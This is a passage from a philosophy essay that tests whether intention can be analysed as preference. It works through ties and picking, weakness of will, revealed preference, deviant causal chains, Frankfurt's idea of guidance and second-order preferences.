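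Chislenko objects that the man might face another tie if he wonders how to use his attention, or whether to dance about instead and take whichever date he ends up nearer to. He might, but most people's eyes come to rest on something without their deciding how to move them. A better objection is that the man prefers the left date only because his attention has already settled on it, so the preference doesn't explain why he goes left. A defender could accept this, because the preference analysis is an account of what an intention is and needn't explain how people come to have one intention and not another.

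In Chislenko's own solution, the preference also forms only after the movement has begun. He holds that an intention is a belief about what one ought to do, so ties are as much a problem for him as for the preference analysis. As a student he used to sit by a river and could never settle how long to stay, so he decided to go home when he noticed that he had already got up and started walking. This usually happened after about an hour. In the same way, he says, the man with the dates can decide to let himself move without intending any particular movement. By the time he notices his hand moving left, the left date is closer, so he has a reason to carry on.

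On this solution, the man intends to take the left date only once he is midway through reaching for it. That is believable when the dates are on the table. It is harder to believe of someone who decides tonight which of Bratman's bookshops to visit tomorrow, since she hasn't begun to move. She can pick one silently, as people pick a number between 1 and 20, and then prefer not to reconsider. Bratman and a defender of the preference analysis disagree about whether the silent pick is already an intention. Bratman thinks people have a basic ability to decide between options that they find equally desirable. The defender has to say that "the one on the left, then" is only a thought until the chooser prefers to stick to it. If she would make plans round it straight away, Bratman's description seems more natural.

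### Pressing a key for two charities

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared what happens in the brain before people pick and before they choose. They studied the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of negative voltage that scalp electrodes record before a voluntary movement. Benjamin Libet had found that it begins before people report having decided to move, and some scientists concluded that the conscious decision comes too late to matter. But Libet's subjects, like those in most later studies, moved for no reason and whenever they liked.

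Maoz and colleagues asked each person to rate 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7, according to how much they would like to support it with a $1,000 donation. Then the names of two organisations appeared on a screen, and the person pressed a key with the left or right hand. In deliberate blocks, the key determined which organisation might get $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, both might get $500 whichever key the person pressed. Each person did 360 trials, half of each kind. If the person pressed nothing for 20 seconds, neither organisation could receive money from that trial. So in the arbitrary blocks people had a reason to press a key but no reason to choose one key over the other. The man with the dates is in the same position.

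The team analysed data from 18 people, who behaved as expected. In the deliberate blocks they took 2.33 seconds on average and chose the organisation they had rated higher 91 per cent of the time. In the arbitrary blocks they took 0.99 seconds, and their presses matched their ratings 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. The readiness potential appeared clearly before arbitrary presses. Before deliberate ones, the average signal in the last half-second did not differ significantly from zero. The signal sloped significantly downwards in 14 of the 18 people before arbitrary presses and in 5 of them before deliberate ones. A later, more purely motor signal was the same in both conditions, as expected if people were preparing the same finger movements.

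To explain this, Maoz and colleagues proposed a model with two components, each with two signals, one for each key, that race towards a threshold. The person's values drive the signals in the component that settles deliberate decisions, while random fluctuations mostly drive them in the component that settles arbitrary ones. If this is right, when people pick, they press a key because of a preference, but noise largely determines which one. That fits the reply that the picker intends only to take one or the other.

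The absence of the potential before deliberate presses is less certain than its presence before arbitrary ones. In the original analysis, the Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, were inconclusive. When the team measured the voltage from a different baseline, the factor was 0.332, narrowly missing their cut-off of 0.33 for substantial evidence of no effect. Other tests favoured absence more clearly, and the difference between the two kinds of decision remained when the team compared each person's faster deliberate trials with their slower arbitrary ones. The stakes of each press were also lower than $1,000, because the money depended on lotteries among trials, blocks and 20 participants. If every entry had an equal chance, a given press had about a 1 in 7,200 chance of deciding where the money went.

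The random component is also partly conjecture. According to *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, the evidence that fluctuations play this role is so far only indirect. The readiness potential can't be used as a measure of intention either, because *Probing for intentions* found no relation between its build-up and people's reports of being aware that they were preparing to move. The experiment with the charities therefore can't show whether someone who pressed the left key intended to press that key in particular.

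### A clarinet or the law

The tie-break of 0.01 won't produce a preference in everyone who lacks one. Joseph Raz discusses someone who could have a career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose she thinks neither career better than the other. If the two were equally good for her, a slightly higher salary at the law firm should make law the better choice. But it may well not, even though she prefers law with the higher salary to law without it. If *A* is law, *A*⁺ is law with the higher salary and *B* is music, then *A*⁺ ≻ *A*, but neither *A* ≻ *B* nor *B* ≻ *A*, and still not *A*⁺ ≻ *B*. This pattern is the mark of what Raz calls *incommensurable* options, where neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. If a rise in salary doesn't produce a ranking, the tiny effort she would save by staying with whichever career came to mind first won't produce one either.

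Choices like this can be among the most important people make. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit suggests that decision theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions. It works less well for very small ones, such as picking a tin, and for very big ones that transform the person who makes them. In *Difficult Choices* (2007), she argues that for someone who aims to maximise a value, a choice can be difficult only in the way a calculation is. More calculation may not help at all for someone torn, as in Sartre's example, between caring for a sick mother and joining the resistance.

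Raz discusses such choices in *Incommensurability and Agency* (1997). He holds that reasons usually make several options eligible and that the person then chooses among them, and he rejects the view that people normally do what they think they have most reason to do. The woman has good reasons to become a clarinettist and can explain her choice by giving them, though she can't explain why she didn't choose the law. For Raz, the will is the ability to choose and act in this way, and it does something that neither reason nor desire has already done.

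Ruth Chang thinks the will can do more. She holds that some options are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. When the reasons people find in their situation leave options on a par, people can create a further reason by committing themselves to one of the options. By committing herself to music, the woman gives the life of a clarinettist an importance to her that it didn't have before, and she may then have most reason to choose it. She can instead drift into a career without committing herself to anything.

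Of the two, Chang's view is easier to combine with the preference analysis, since on her view the woman who commits herself ends up with a reason to rank one career first. But if committing herself is an act of will, it comes before the ranking it makes possible, and no preference between the careers explains it. A defender of the analysis would have to say that committing herself to music is the same thing as coming to prefer it. That is possible if preferences don't have to follow from a prior judgement of what is better. This reply rules out the version of the analysis on which a preference is such a judgement, because she never judges a musician's life better than a lawyer's on the merits she started with.

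On Raz's view, the woman might become a clarinettist and still think life as a lawyer neither better nor worse than her own. A defender of the preference analysis can point out that she turned down the law firm and felt no urge to reconsider. But unless her behaviour alone is enough to make this a preference, it is hard to say whether she has one or is keeping to a decision without one.

### Brushing one's teeth against one's better judgement

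In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Davidson describes a man who has just settled into bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, missing one night will hardly matter, and getting up may spoil his sleep. He judges that, everything considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway. Davidson uses the example to show that weakness of will need not involve temptation or vice.

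Davidson's two comparative principles make this puzzling. One links judging an action better to wanting more to do it, and the other links wanting more to do it to doing it. Together they seem to imply that the man couldn't intentionally get up if he judged it better to stay in bed and believed he could stay there.

Davidson kept both principles and argued that they are consistent with weakness of will. The man acts against a conditional judgement, that staying in bed is better relative to all the reasons he has considered. The principles concern only all-out judgements, and his all-out judgement is that brushing is better, so he brushes. The two judgements are consistent, just as evidence can make rain likely without entailing that it will rain. His fault is that he breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, the requirement to do what we judge best on the basis of all the available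 reasons.

On this solution, nobody acts against a preference in the sense that matters for intention, because the unconditional judgement always agrees with the act. This describes well the people who draw the wrong conclusion from their own reasons. But it seems false of the smoker who says, without adding "on the whole", that lighting this cigarette is the worse thing to do, and then lights it. Her smoking seems to be the only sign that she judges smoking better outright.

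Other philosophers think that "wants more" has two meanings here. Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), separated how highly someone values an option from how strongly she is motivated to take it. The smoker values not smoking more but is more strongly motivated to smoke. Davidson's principle about judging is plausible if wanting more means valuing more, and his principle about acting is plausible if it means being more strongly motivated. Read this way, the principles are compatible with weakness of will. Mele also argues that the strength of a desire can fail to match the person's assessment of its object.

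A defender of the preference analysis who accepts this distinction has to say which ranking is the intention. If it is the judged one, the smoker intends to leave the cigarette in the packet, though she is lighting it on purpose. So it has to be the motivational one. That makes the analysis somewhat less appealing, because a motivational ranking need not express what the person thinks best, and Lumer's volitive function was to express what the agent wants, all things weighed. The analysis also needs a way to measure the strength of motivation without looking at what the smoker finally does. Measures such as how far she would walk to buy a packet, or how often her attention returns to it, are available, but they may give different results.

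Chislenko instead thinks that the person who eats dessert against her better judgement holds two conflicting beliefs, that she should eat it and that she shouldn't, and acts on one of them. She may hold the other more strongly or more reflectively. Since he thinks intentions are beliefs of this kind, on his view she also has two conflicting intentions. He argues that we can recognise both beliefs by ordinary signs, such as felt conviction, what she tells other people and what she relies on in further reasoning.

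This doesn't simply carry over to the preference analysis. A person can hold two conflicting beliefs, but strict preference is asymmetric, so she would need two separate rankings to prefer eating the dessert to leaving it and also the reverse. Something else would then have to determine which ranking she acts on, and preferences would lose one of their advantages over desires.

### The smaller apple

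In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen argued that people also act against their own interests for reasons other than weakness. He distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. If knowing that somebody is being tortured makes you miserable, and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, and partly for your own sake. If it doesn't make you worse off, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. Sen defined commitment as choosing an act that you believe will bring you less personal welfare than another available act.

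One of his illustrations is about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," the first boy says, and the second replies that he then has nothing to complain about. The reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the other's pleasure pleased him. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners, even though he would have preferred the large one.

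This is a serious objection to economists who treat a single ranking as showing both what people choose and what is good for them, but it is less serious for the preference analysis. The boy would get more pleasure from the large apple, but he could still rank taking the small one higher once he counts his manners. Hausman has made a similar reply to Sen, arguing that if preferences are total rankings that include everything the agent considers relevant, then moral commitments help shape them.

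When people say they acted against their wishes, as in "I didn't want to, but duty called," they seem to report an action without any desire behind it. *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead* points out that "I don't want to" is ambiguous. It can mean that someone lacks a desire to do the thing, or that she has a desire *not* to do it, which is compatible with also having a desire to do it. People often mean the second. Tolvanen describes a similar distinction in the literature between appetitive desires, which involve something like craving, and blander volitive desires, which can include a desire to clean the toilet. Similarly, a person who says "I'd prefer not to" about keeping a promise may mean that, setting the promise aside, she would rank staying at home first.

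Sen later gave an example that is harder to treat this way. You are enjoying the sun in a window seat on a plane when the man next to you asks you to pull down the shade so he can see his screen and play a computer game you think is silly. You pull it down. You don't share his goal, and you may not even think playing the game is good for him. Sen argues that you can act on another person's goal without making it your own. A defender will say that you preferred agreeing to refusing. That may be true, since you may think how he spends his flight is up to him. But if the defender's only evidence for the preference is that you pulled down the shade, the preference doesn't explain why you did it.

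### Defining preference by choice

The defender could avoid all these counterexamples at once by defining preference as whatever people do when they have the options. The escape takes three steps:

1. By definition, *S* prefers *A* to *B* if and only if *S* does *A* when both are available.
2. The claim to defend is that, when both are available, *S* does the one she prefers.
3. Putting the definition into the claim gives: when both are available, *S* does the one that she does when both are available.

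Nothing anyone did could make the third statement false. It implies that the man who went left preferred the left date, the man in the bathroom preferred brushing his teeth, and you preferred the shade down. The economist Murray Rothbard drew the first of these conclusions in 1956. He held that no action can demonstrate indifference and that Buridan's ass, which could also starve, prefers eating to starving. But going to the other bundle would have satisfied the same preference. Most economists use a weaker definition, on which taking one option shows only that the person considered it at least as good as the others. That leaves room for indifference, but then a single act doesn't show whether the person picked or chose.

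The definition also leaves condition 4 without explanatory content, as Fehige's worry about such explanations suggests. To say that *S* preferred *A* is at best to say that this act fits a pattern in what she does. Such patterns are useful to know about, but philosophers on all sides of this debate already agree that they exist and disagree about what produces them.

The definition also would not separate agents from anything else. A coin-sorting machine sends small coins down one chute when both chutes are open, a thermostat switches the boiler off in a warm room, and rainwater takes one gully rather than another. All of them would have preferences among their own "actions". A machine that broke ties with random numbers would even seem to pick. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, notices something similar in economics, where the neoclassical theory of consumer demand can count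 a whole family as one consumer, even though neoclassical economists have little sympathy with the idea of a group mind.

Counting only real *choices*, made by someone who knows that there are alternatives, would exclude the rainwater and the coin sorter, but only because they don't know anything. The definition of preference would contribute nothing. Requiring consistent choices gives the theory some testable content, but it doesn't help either. For example, if someone takes *x* when *y* is available, she shouldn't take *y* from a larger set that still includes *x*. A well-made coin sorter may never break such rules, while people do, sometimes for good reasons. In another of Sen's examples, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. We can make her choices consistent by redescribing the option she declined as "taking the last apple", but this helps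 only because we know what she cares about.

### What revealed preference is for

These objections apply to the definition as an account of why people act. Economists who study revealed preference usually have a different aim, which is to predict what people will buy if prices change. They can observe purchases but not minds. If a set of purchases is consistent in the right way, they can represent it with a ranking and use the ranking to predict further purchases, without taking a view on what the shopper was thinking.

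Hausman argues that even this purpose requires a mental notion of preference. His example is Romeo, who kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead. Life with her was in fact available, but his choice doesn't reveal that he prefers death to it. What someone's choices show about her preferences depends on what she believes, so we can't define preference by choice alone. Economists also often need to describe preferences between things that nobody gets to choose between. In game theory, for example, players rank the outcomes, but each chooses only a strategy, and the outcome also depends on what the others do.

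Johanna Thoma replies in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) that these arguments show only that economists have to describe the options as the person sees them. Romeo believes his options are to die or to live without Juliet, and he chooses to die. Under that description, his preference can still consist only in how he chooses between them. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism, because it uses the person's beliefs to describe the options but still treats preference itself as behavioural.

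If Thoma is right, a behavioural notion of preference can respect the first two conditions of the preference analysis, since it can require that the agent represent the options and take them to be open to her. That would exclude the rainwater, but it would not help the notion meet the fourth condition. An economist may welcome a notion that applies equally to someone who takes the train because she likes it, someone who takes it out of duty and someone who picked it, since they all buy the same ticket. The preference analysis has to distinguish these passengers, at least by whether a preference led them to take the train.

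## Preferred movements that are not actions

A passenger who prefers the train to the car might be so relieved to see it pull in that she faints and falls through the open door. Her preference led to the movement she preferred, but the movement wasn't intentional, or even something she did. Cases like this threaten the sufficiency claim. In the easier cases, it is fairly clear which of the four conditions fails.

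### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who are very interested in the weather. They think, feel and hope for sunshine, but they can't move and have no disposition to behave in any way. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, reads Strawson as arguing mainly against the view that wanting something is being disposed to act, and thinks the argument succeeds. Strawson himself connects wanting with pleasure and displeasure.

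A Weather Watcher that prefers sun to rain is no problem for the preference analysis, because its preference isn't for an action of its own. A Weather Watcher might instead think of crawling into the shade and prefer that to staying put. If it knows that it is rooted, it fails the power condition. But if it has never tried to move and assumes that it could, it meets conditions 1 to 3, so on the analysis it intends to crawl, even though it could never carry out that or any other preference about moving.

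This last creature has no capacity to act, whatever it intends, so it is a counterexample to the version of the sufficiency claim that requires only ranking. Someone could still argue that preferring an action includes a tendency to do it. But if Strawson is right that wanting doesn't include such a tendency, they would have to explain why preferring does.

Weather Watchers might still perform mental actions. If one of them prefers thinking about the wind to thinking about the clouds, and its attention shifts because of that preference, it has arguably done something. Not all thinking is like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would be odd to intend to think a particular thought before thinking it. But a Weather Watcher that could direct its attention would be an agent in a limited way, so the sufficiency claim needs preferences that can have effects, though not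 necessarily on a body.

### Staying, falling and sneezing

Locke imagines a man who is asleep when others carry him into a room and lock him in. When he wakes, he finds someone he has longed to see, and he gladly stays. Locke says the man stays voluntarily, although he isn't free to leave.

As long as the man doesn't know about the lock, he thinks he can leave, and he prefers to stay. It is less clear whether he stays *because* he prefers to, since the lock would have kept him there anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that his staying can have two causes, the lock and his volition. On a stricter test, which requires a cause to make a difference, his preference is not a cause of his still being in the room. It could still be a cause of his leaving the door handle alone, because he would have tried the handle if he had preferred to go. All four conditions therefore seem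 to hold, and the analysis correctly implies that he stays intentionally. If someone tells him about the lock, he may be just as glad to be there, but he no longer intends to stay, because he no longer thinks he could leave.

Staying is a way of not doing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Sartorio holds that an intentional omission is the absence of an action, caused by the absence of an intention. On that view, the man stays because he doesn't intend to leave, and his preference for staying plays no part. Clarke replies that people who intentionally omit to do something usually intend not to do it, and that this intention plays an important causal role. Clarke's account seems to fit this man better, since he stays because he enjoys the company.

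In another of Locke's examples, a bridge breaks under a man and he falls into the river, though he prefers not to. We can reverse his preference to test the sufficiency claim. It is a hot day, he has been thinking about a swim, and he is delighted when the planks give way, so he prefers falling to not falling. But he knows that he can't stop himself, so the power condition fails. Condition 4 also fails, because he falls because the bridge broke.

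Similarly, a woman whose nose has been tickling for a minute is glad when she finally sneezes, but the pepper, not her preference, caused the sneeze. If she could have held it back and preferred not to, she intentionally *let* it come, which is something she did but is not the same as sneezing intentionally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sneezing and blushing as things people "do" only in a minimal sense. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson similarly treats "doing" as a blank that almost any verb can fill. He gives the example of becoming exactly 55 years, 72 days, 11 hours and 59 minutes old at noon on the day of writing, which had nothing to do with his desires.

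This creates a problem for condition 4, which says that S *does* A because of the preference. If "does" means "performs an action", the analysis is circular because it uses the idea of action to explain action. If it means only that S's body moves in a certain way, the analysis avoids the circularity, but any movement that a preference causes will count as an action.

### The nephew and the climber

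In 1966, Roderick Chisholm described a nephew who sets out to kill his uncle for an inheritance. On the drive to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew preferred killing his uncle to letting him live, thought that he could do either, and killed him because of that preference, since otherwise he wouldn't have been on the road. But he didn't kill him intentionally. This is a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right mental state causes the matching event in the wrong way.

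Davidson takes another example from Daniel Bennett. A gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong thought that the events must roughly follow the agent's reasoning about how to reach his goal. The gunman had reasoned that a bullet would kill the victim, so the stampede did not follow his reasoning. A defender of the preference analysis can similarly include how the goal is reached in what the agent prefers. The nephew preferred killing his uncle at the house to letting him live, but he didn't kill him at the house.

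Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects to a detailed proposal of this kind by Mele and Moser. He argues that the proposal changes what the agent intended, and that a new accident can always defeat the more detailed plan. A gunman plans to kill someone by hitting her in the chest. The bullet hits her chest and her bulletproof vest stops it, but the impact knocks her onto a knife, which kills her. In another case, everything goes exactly as planned, but only because an invisible superhero catches the bullet halfway and steers it to the target. Di Nucci thinks the agent lacks control in each case.

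He is right about the superhero, but the case of the pigs is less clear. A gunman can't control an ordinary bullet after it leaves the barrel either. The difference seems to be that a good shot can rely on the bullet but not on the pigs. A farmer who had trained his pigs to charge at the sound of a gun could use them to kill someone intentionally. Mele and Moser's analysis includes conditions about skill and reliability, which are more helpful here than further details of the causal route.

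The nephew's case isn't a serious objection to the claim about agency. His uncle's death is only what Edwards called a remote object of his preference. The nephew still turns the steering wheel intentionally, whatever happens to his uncle.

The trouble comes earlier in Davidson's example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hand loosens, although he never chose to let go. The example tests the preference analysis if we add that he compares letting go with holding on, finds that he prefers letting go, and is so shocked by this that his hand goes slack. He then meets all four conditions, if "does A" in condition 4 means only that his hand opens.

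A preference faces this problem just as a want and a belief do. Davidson considers adding that the climber's want and belief combine to make him want to loosen his hold, but sees that we would still have to ask how *that* want opened his hand. The same question arises for a preference, and for theories on which an intention or a volition causes the movement, since either of these could unnerve the climber just as well. So the problem is no reason to prefer one of those theories to the preference analysis.

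Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions. In his essay on intending, he admits that he had once expected to do it without circularity. He thought the causal theory could still show that an action involves no mysterious act of will, even if it could not define acting with an intention. A defender of the preference analysis could accept the same limit, but the sufficiency claim would lose much of its interest. The defender would be claiming that a being is an agent if its preferences can cause its movements in the right way, without specifying what that way is.

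The climber is still an agent, since on other days he lets go of ropes intentionally. A counterexample to the sufficiency claim must involve a creature whose preferences can only move it in the way that his did. One example would be an intelligent limpet that can compare clinging to its rock with letting go, but whose muscles fail from fright whenever it prefers letting go. It can prefer its own actions, and its preferences cause the matching movements, but it never lets go on purpose.

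### Frankfurt's guidance

Harry Frankfurt argued in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that actions differ from other movements in that the person guides them while they are happening. He objected to causal theories because they base the distinction on what came before the movement. Behaviour is purposive, he says, when something is ready to adjust its course if other forces interfere, and it is an action when that readiness is the agent's own. The adjustments don't have to take place. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is guiding the car because he is prepared and able to intervene.

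Frankfurt applied this to animals too. A spider walking along the ground guides its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and moves them in the same pattern, the spider isn't guiding them. Frankfurt thought this was the same contrast as between a person raising her arm and her arm merely going up. If so, the difference can't depend on abilities that spiders lack.

The climber isn't guiding his hand. If the rope had caught on his glove, his slack fingers wouldn't have worked it free. In a harder version, he notices that his fingers are slipping and could tighten them, but decides to leave the outcome to chance. He wouldn't help the rope along if it caught, so he isn't guiding the opening of his hand, but he is intentionally not stopping his hand from opening. This seems right, and it makes him like the woman who let herself sneeze.

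The limpet isn't guiding its muscles either, so guidance deals with both cases. It is harder to say when guidance is the agent's own. When the light fades, a mechanism in a person's body widens her pupils, but *she* isn't guiding them. Frankfurt can't explain the difference by saying that guiding is something she does, because that would make the account circular. Di Nucci avoids the circle by treating guidance as a passive form of control, the ability to intervene, but the mechanism that adjusts the pupils can intervene too.

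The preference analysis suggests that, at least for people, the guidance is the person's own when the adjustments serve what she prefers. She can't make her pupils narrower just by preferring them narrower. A defender of Frankfurt will object that this leaves out the spider, if spiders don't compare their options. The objection is fair against an account of purposive behaviour in general, but less so against an account of intentional agency.

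Di Nucci goes further and argues that if control is necessary for action, causal theories are false, because they define an action by its causal history alone. This follows only if control can't itself be a kind of causing. But he accepts that guidance may consist of causal mechanisms, and denies only that these must include states such as desires and intentions as the causes of the action. A defender of the preference analysis can therefore agree that action requires guidance but disagree with him about what provides it.

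### When the movement follows the details

Markus Schlosser's repair, which Di Nucci discusses, keeps the mental cause but requires it to cause the movement in virtue of its content, or what it is about. The climber's intention opens his hand only by making him nervous. Schlosser says that nervousness has no content, so it can't cause the movement in virtue of content.

Tännsjö objects that ordinary actions also have parts that don't respond to the content of a wish. When he kicks a ball, his leg makes many small movements that he has no particular wish to make. Di Nucci considers the reply that someone can kick a ball intentionally without intentionally raising his leg by 12 centimetres. He isn't satisfied with it, because the kicker had to move his leg to kick the ball and wouldn't deny that he meant to move it.

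It may be better to ask what would have happened if the climber had preferred something slightly different:

| What he prefers | If he is in control | If the thought of letting out rope unnerves him |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go completely | All the rope runs out | All the rope runs out |
| Letting out half a metre | Half a metre runs out | All the rope runs out |
| Holding on | No rope runs out | No rope runs out |

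When nervousness is responsible, the climber's preference still affects whether he drops his partner, as the first and last rows show, but not how much rope he lets out. This way of drawing the distinction doesn't depend on whether nervousness has content. The signals from the brain to the hand have no content in the ordinary sense either, but they differ depending on whether he prefers to let out half a metre or the whole rope.

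Suppose the climber's alarm varied so exactly with the length of rope he prefers that his hand let out just that much. If this happened once, by luck, he wouldn't have let the rope out intentionally. But if it happened every day with every length, it would be strange to insist that he never lets it out intentionally. He would just have an unusual way of controlling his hand. So we need to know whether there is a reliable connection between what he prefers and how he moves, which one occasion can't show.

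Another counterexample remains even if the movements must be sensitive to the person's preferences. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's preferences from his brain and, each time, decides to stimulate his muscles to produce the movement he prefers. The movements follow every detail of the preferences, but it is doubtful that the patient is the one making them. If an assistant instead merely holds two wires together so that the patient's own signals get through, the patient does seem to act. Sensitivity to preferences can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases.

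### A preference as a set point

Lumer's definition of an action-generating mechanism already includes a reliable connection. An attitude provides the set point for behaviour and has to cause that behaviour "rather reliably and internally". Lumer takes this attitude to be a belief about which option is best, but a preference that isn't a belief could play the same role.

A simple control system shows what this adds. Let *r* be the length of rope that the climber prefers to let out, and *y* the length he has let out so far. A moment later, the length is

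*y*′ = *y* + *k*(*r* − *y*) + *d*,

where *k* is how strongly his hand responds to the remaining gap and *d* is any outside disturbance. With *r* = 50 centimetres and *k* = 0.5, he has let out 25, then 37.5, then 43.75 centimetres. If the rope jams during the second step and costs him 10 centimetres, the lengths are 25, 27.5 and 38.75. In the third step he lets out 11.25 centimetres rather than 6.25, because he has further to go. When fright opens his hand, the rope runs out without any comparison between *y* and *r*.

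Human movement seems to involve something like this. On a model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the motor system uses copies of its commands to predict how the body will move. It then compares the prediction with the intended movement and with sensory feedback, and corrects any difference without the person thinking about it. This also provides a better answer to Tännsjö. The kicker's preference only has to set the goal of kicking the ball, and his motor system can determine how high to raise his leg.

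On Lumer's definition, the climber can intend to let go without letting go intentionally. His preference is of the type that normally provides a set point, but this time it opens his hand without providing one. The limpet's preferences never provide a set point, so it has no action-generating mechanism and isn't an agent. The nephew has such a mechanism and uses it to drive to the house, but it doesn't steer the car towards the pedestrian.

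The word "internally" seems to exclude the patient whose movements depend on a neurophysiologist. But someone with an artificial hand that responds to signals from her brain can surely act with it, although part of the mechanism is outside her original body. If the hand counts as internal because it reliably does what she prefers, a sufficiently obedient neurophysiologist should count too. Requiring that no other agent's decision come between the preference and the movement would give the right results in both cases, but this requirement relies on the idea of an agent, which the sufficiency claim was supposed to help explain.

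### Has control taken over?

In the repaired version of condition 4, S's preference guides the movement by providing its set point, which is a substantial change. Edwards could treat the connection between preference and movement as a fact about how we are made, separate from the nature of willing. The limpet case shows that an account of agency must include this connection, since whether a creature acts depends on the kind of connection it has.

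Control explains why a movement is something the agent does, and preference explains why she does that rather than something else she could have controlled just as well. The kind of agency the preference analysis is about requires both. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set point and corrects the difference, but somebody else chose the set point, and the thermostat has no preferences. Lumer's creatures bred to obey can control their movements much better than a thermostat can, but the orders they carry out don't reflect anything they want. A Weather Watcher, by contrast, wants things but can't control anything, except perhaps its attention.

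The sufficiency claim is therefore false for a being that can only rank its actions, and for one whose rankings merely cause the matching movements. It is plausible for a being whose preferences guide what it does, apart from the unsolved problem about other agents in the chain. The identity claim, by contrast, is compatible with the cases of the climber and the limpet. Their preferences can still be intentions, because conditions 1 to 3 don't specify how an intention has to produce a movement.

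A theory that treats intention as a separate state needs the same account of control, since intentions can unnerve people too. Some philosophers reject all causal theories of this kind because they think such theories leave out the agent. They say instead that the agent herself, or an uncaused act of will, causes the movement. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that neither view explains what her control over the movement consists in.

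## Preferences about one's own preferences

A smoker can control her actions as well as anyone. She compares lighting a cigarette with leaving it in the packet, prefers lighting it, and steers the flame to the tip. On the preference analysis, she lights it intentionally, even if we add the requirement that her preference guide the movement. She may also wish that she preferred to leave it in the packet. Many philosophers think that such a wish separates people who govern themselves from creatures that merely act on their preferences. If so, the four conditions leave out something important about people, even if they are perhaps a complete account of intentional action.

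### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not to have a certain desire a second-order desire. He uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person, or would move her if she acted.

Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what craving the drug feels like. The doctor wants the craving but not the drug, and he may make sure he can't get any. A *second-order volition*, by contrast, is a wish that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt thinks that only beings with second-order volitions are persons. He calls agents without them *wantons*, a group that includes all nonhuman animals that have desires and all very young children.

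Frankfurt illustrates this with addicts whose craving is irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants his desire to refrain to move him. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt says this man's will is not free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But he takes the drug freely, and he may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own.

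The wanton addict can meet all four conditions of the preference analysis. He can compare taking the drug now with waiting until evening, prefer taking it now, and take it for that reason. Frankfurt agrees that a wanton may deliberate and have "rational faculties of a high order", but the wanton never asks whether his desires are worth having. So Frankfurt doesn't deny that a wanton acts intentionally.

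The addicts raise a question about the power condition. If the willing addict knows his craving is irresistible, he may not think he could refrain, and the analysis would then imply that he doesn't take the drug intentionally. A defender can reply that an action is in someone's power when she would do it if she preferred to. The addict would refrain if he were more strongly motivated to, even though his addiction prevents him from having that motivation. Locke's man in the locked room, by contrast, would still be there however much he preferred to leave.

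### A smoker's two rankings

Frankfurt writes mostly about desires, but in a footnote he says that second-order volitions express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences". Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (1974) develops the idea in terms of preference. In Jeffrey's decision theory, people rank propositions by how good they expect things to be if each one is true. *She smokes* and *she prefers smoking to abstaining* are both propositions, so both can appear in the same person's ranking.

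Let *S* be smoking and *A* abstaining. A reluctant smoker has these two preferences:

- *S* ≻ *A*
- (*A* ≻ *S*) ≻ (*S* ≻ *A*)

This doesn't violate asymmetry, because her first preference is between two actions and the other is between two preferences. Suppose she values the possible combinations as follows:

| | She smokes | She abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking | 4 | 1 |
| She prefers abstaining | 2 | 9 |

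Since she does prefer smoking, she compares the numbers in the top row, where smoking has 4 and abstaining has 1. Abstaining would be good for her lungs, but she would spend the day craving a cigarette. If she could swap her preference for the opposite one, and acted on whichever she had, she would go from 4 to 9. So she prefers smoking, but she also prefers preferring to abstain.

This works only because the craving affects how much abstaining is worth to her. If it made no difference, the two rows would be the same. If abstaining were worth 9 in both, she would already prefer it. If it were worth 1 in both, she would have no reason to want a preference that would take her from 4 to 1. Critics of Jeffrey argue more generally that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the preferences she actually has. If they are right, we can't describe the unwilling addict as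 preferring, all things considered, to have different preferences. It is more natural to say that she is more strongly motivated to take the drug but judges it better not to, which uses two senses of "prefer".

Economists have used second-order preferences for another purpose. *Preference over preferences* defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. Someone who prefers "preferring *x* to *y*" values the act of willingly giving up *y* for *x*. Her second-order preference is therefore about her own actions, though it is also about how she chooses.

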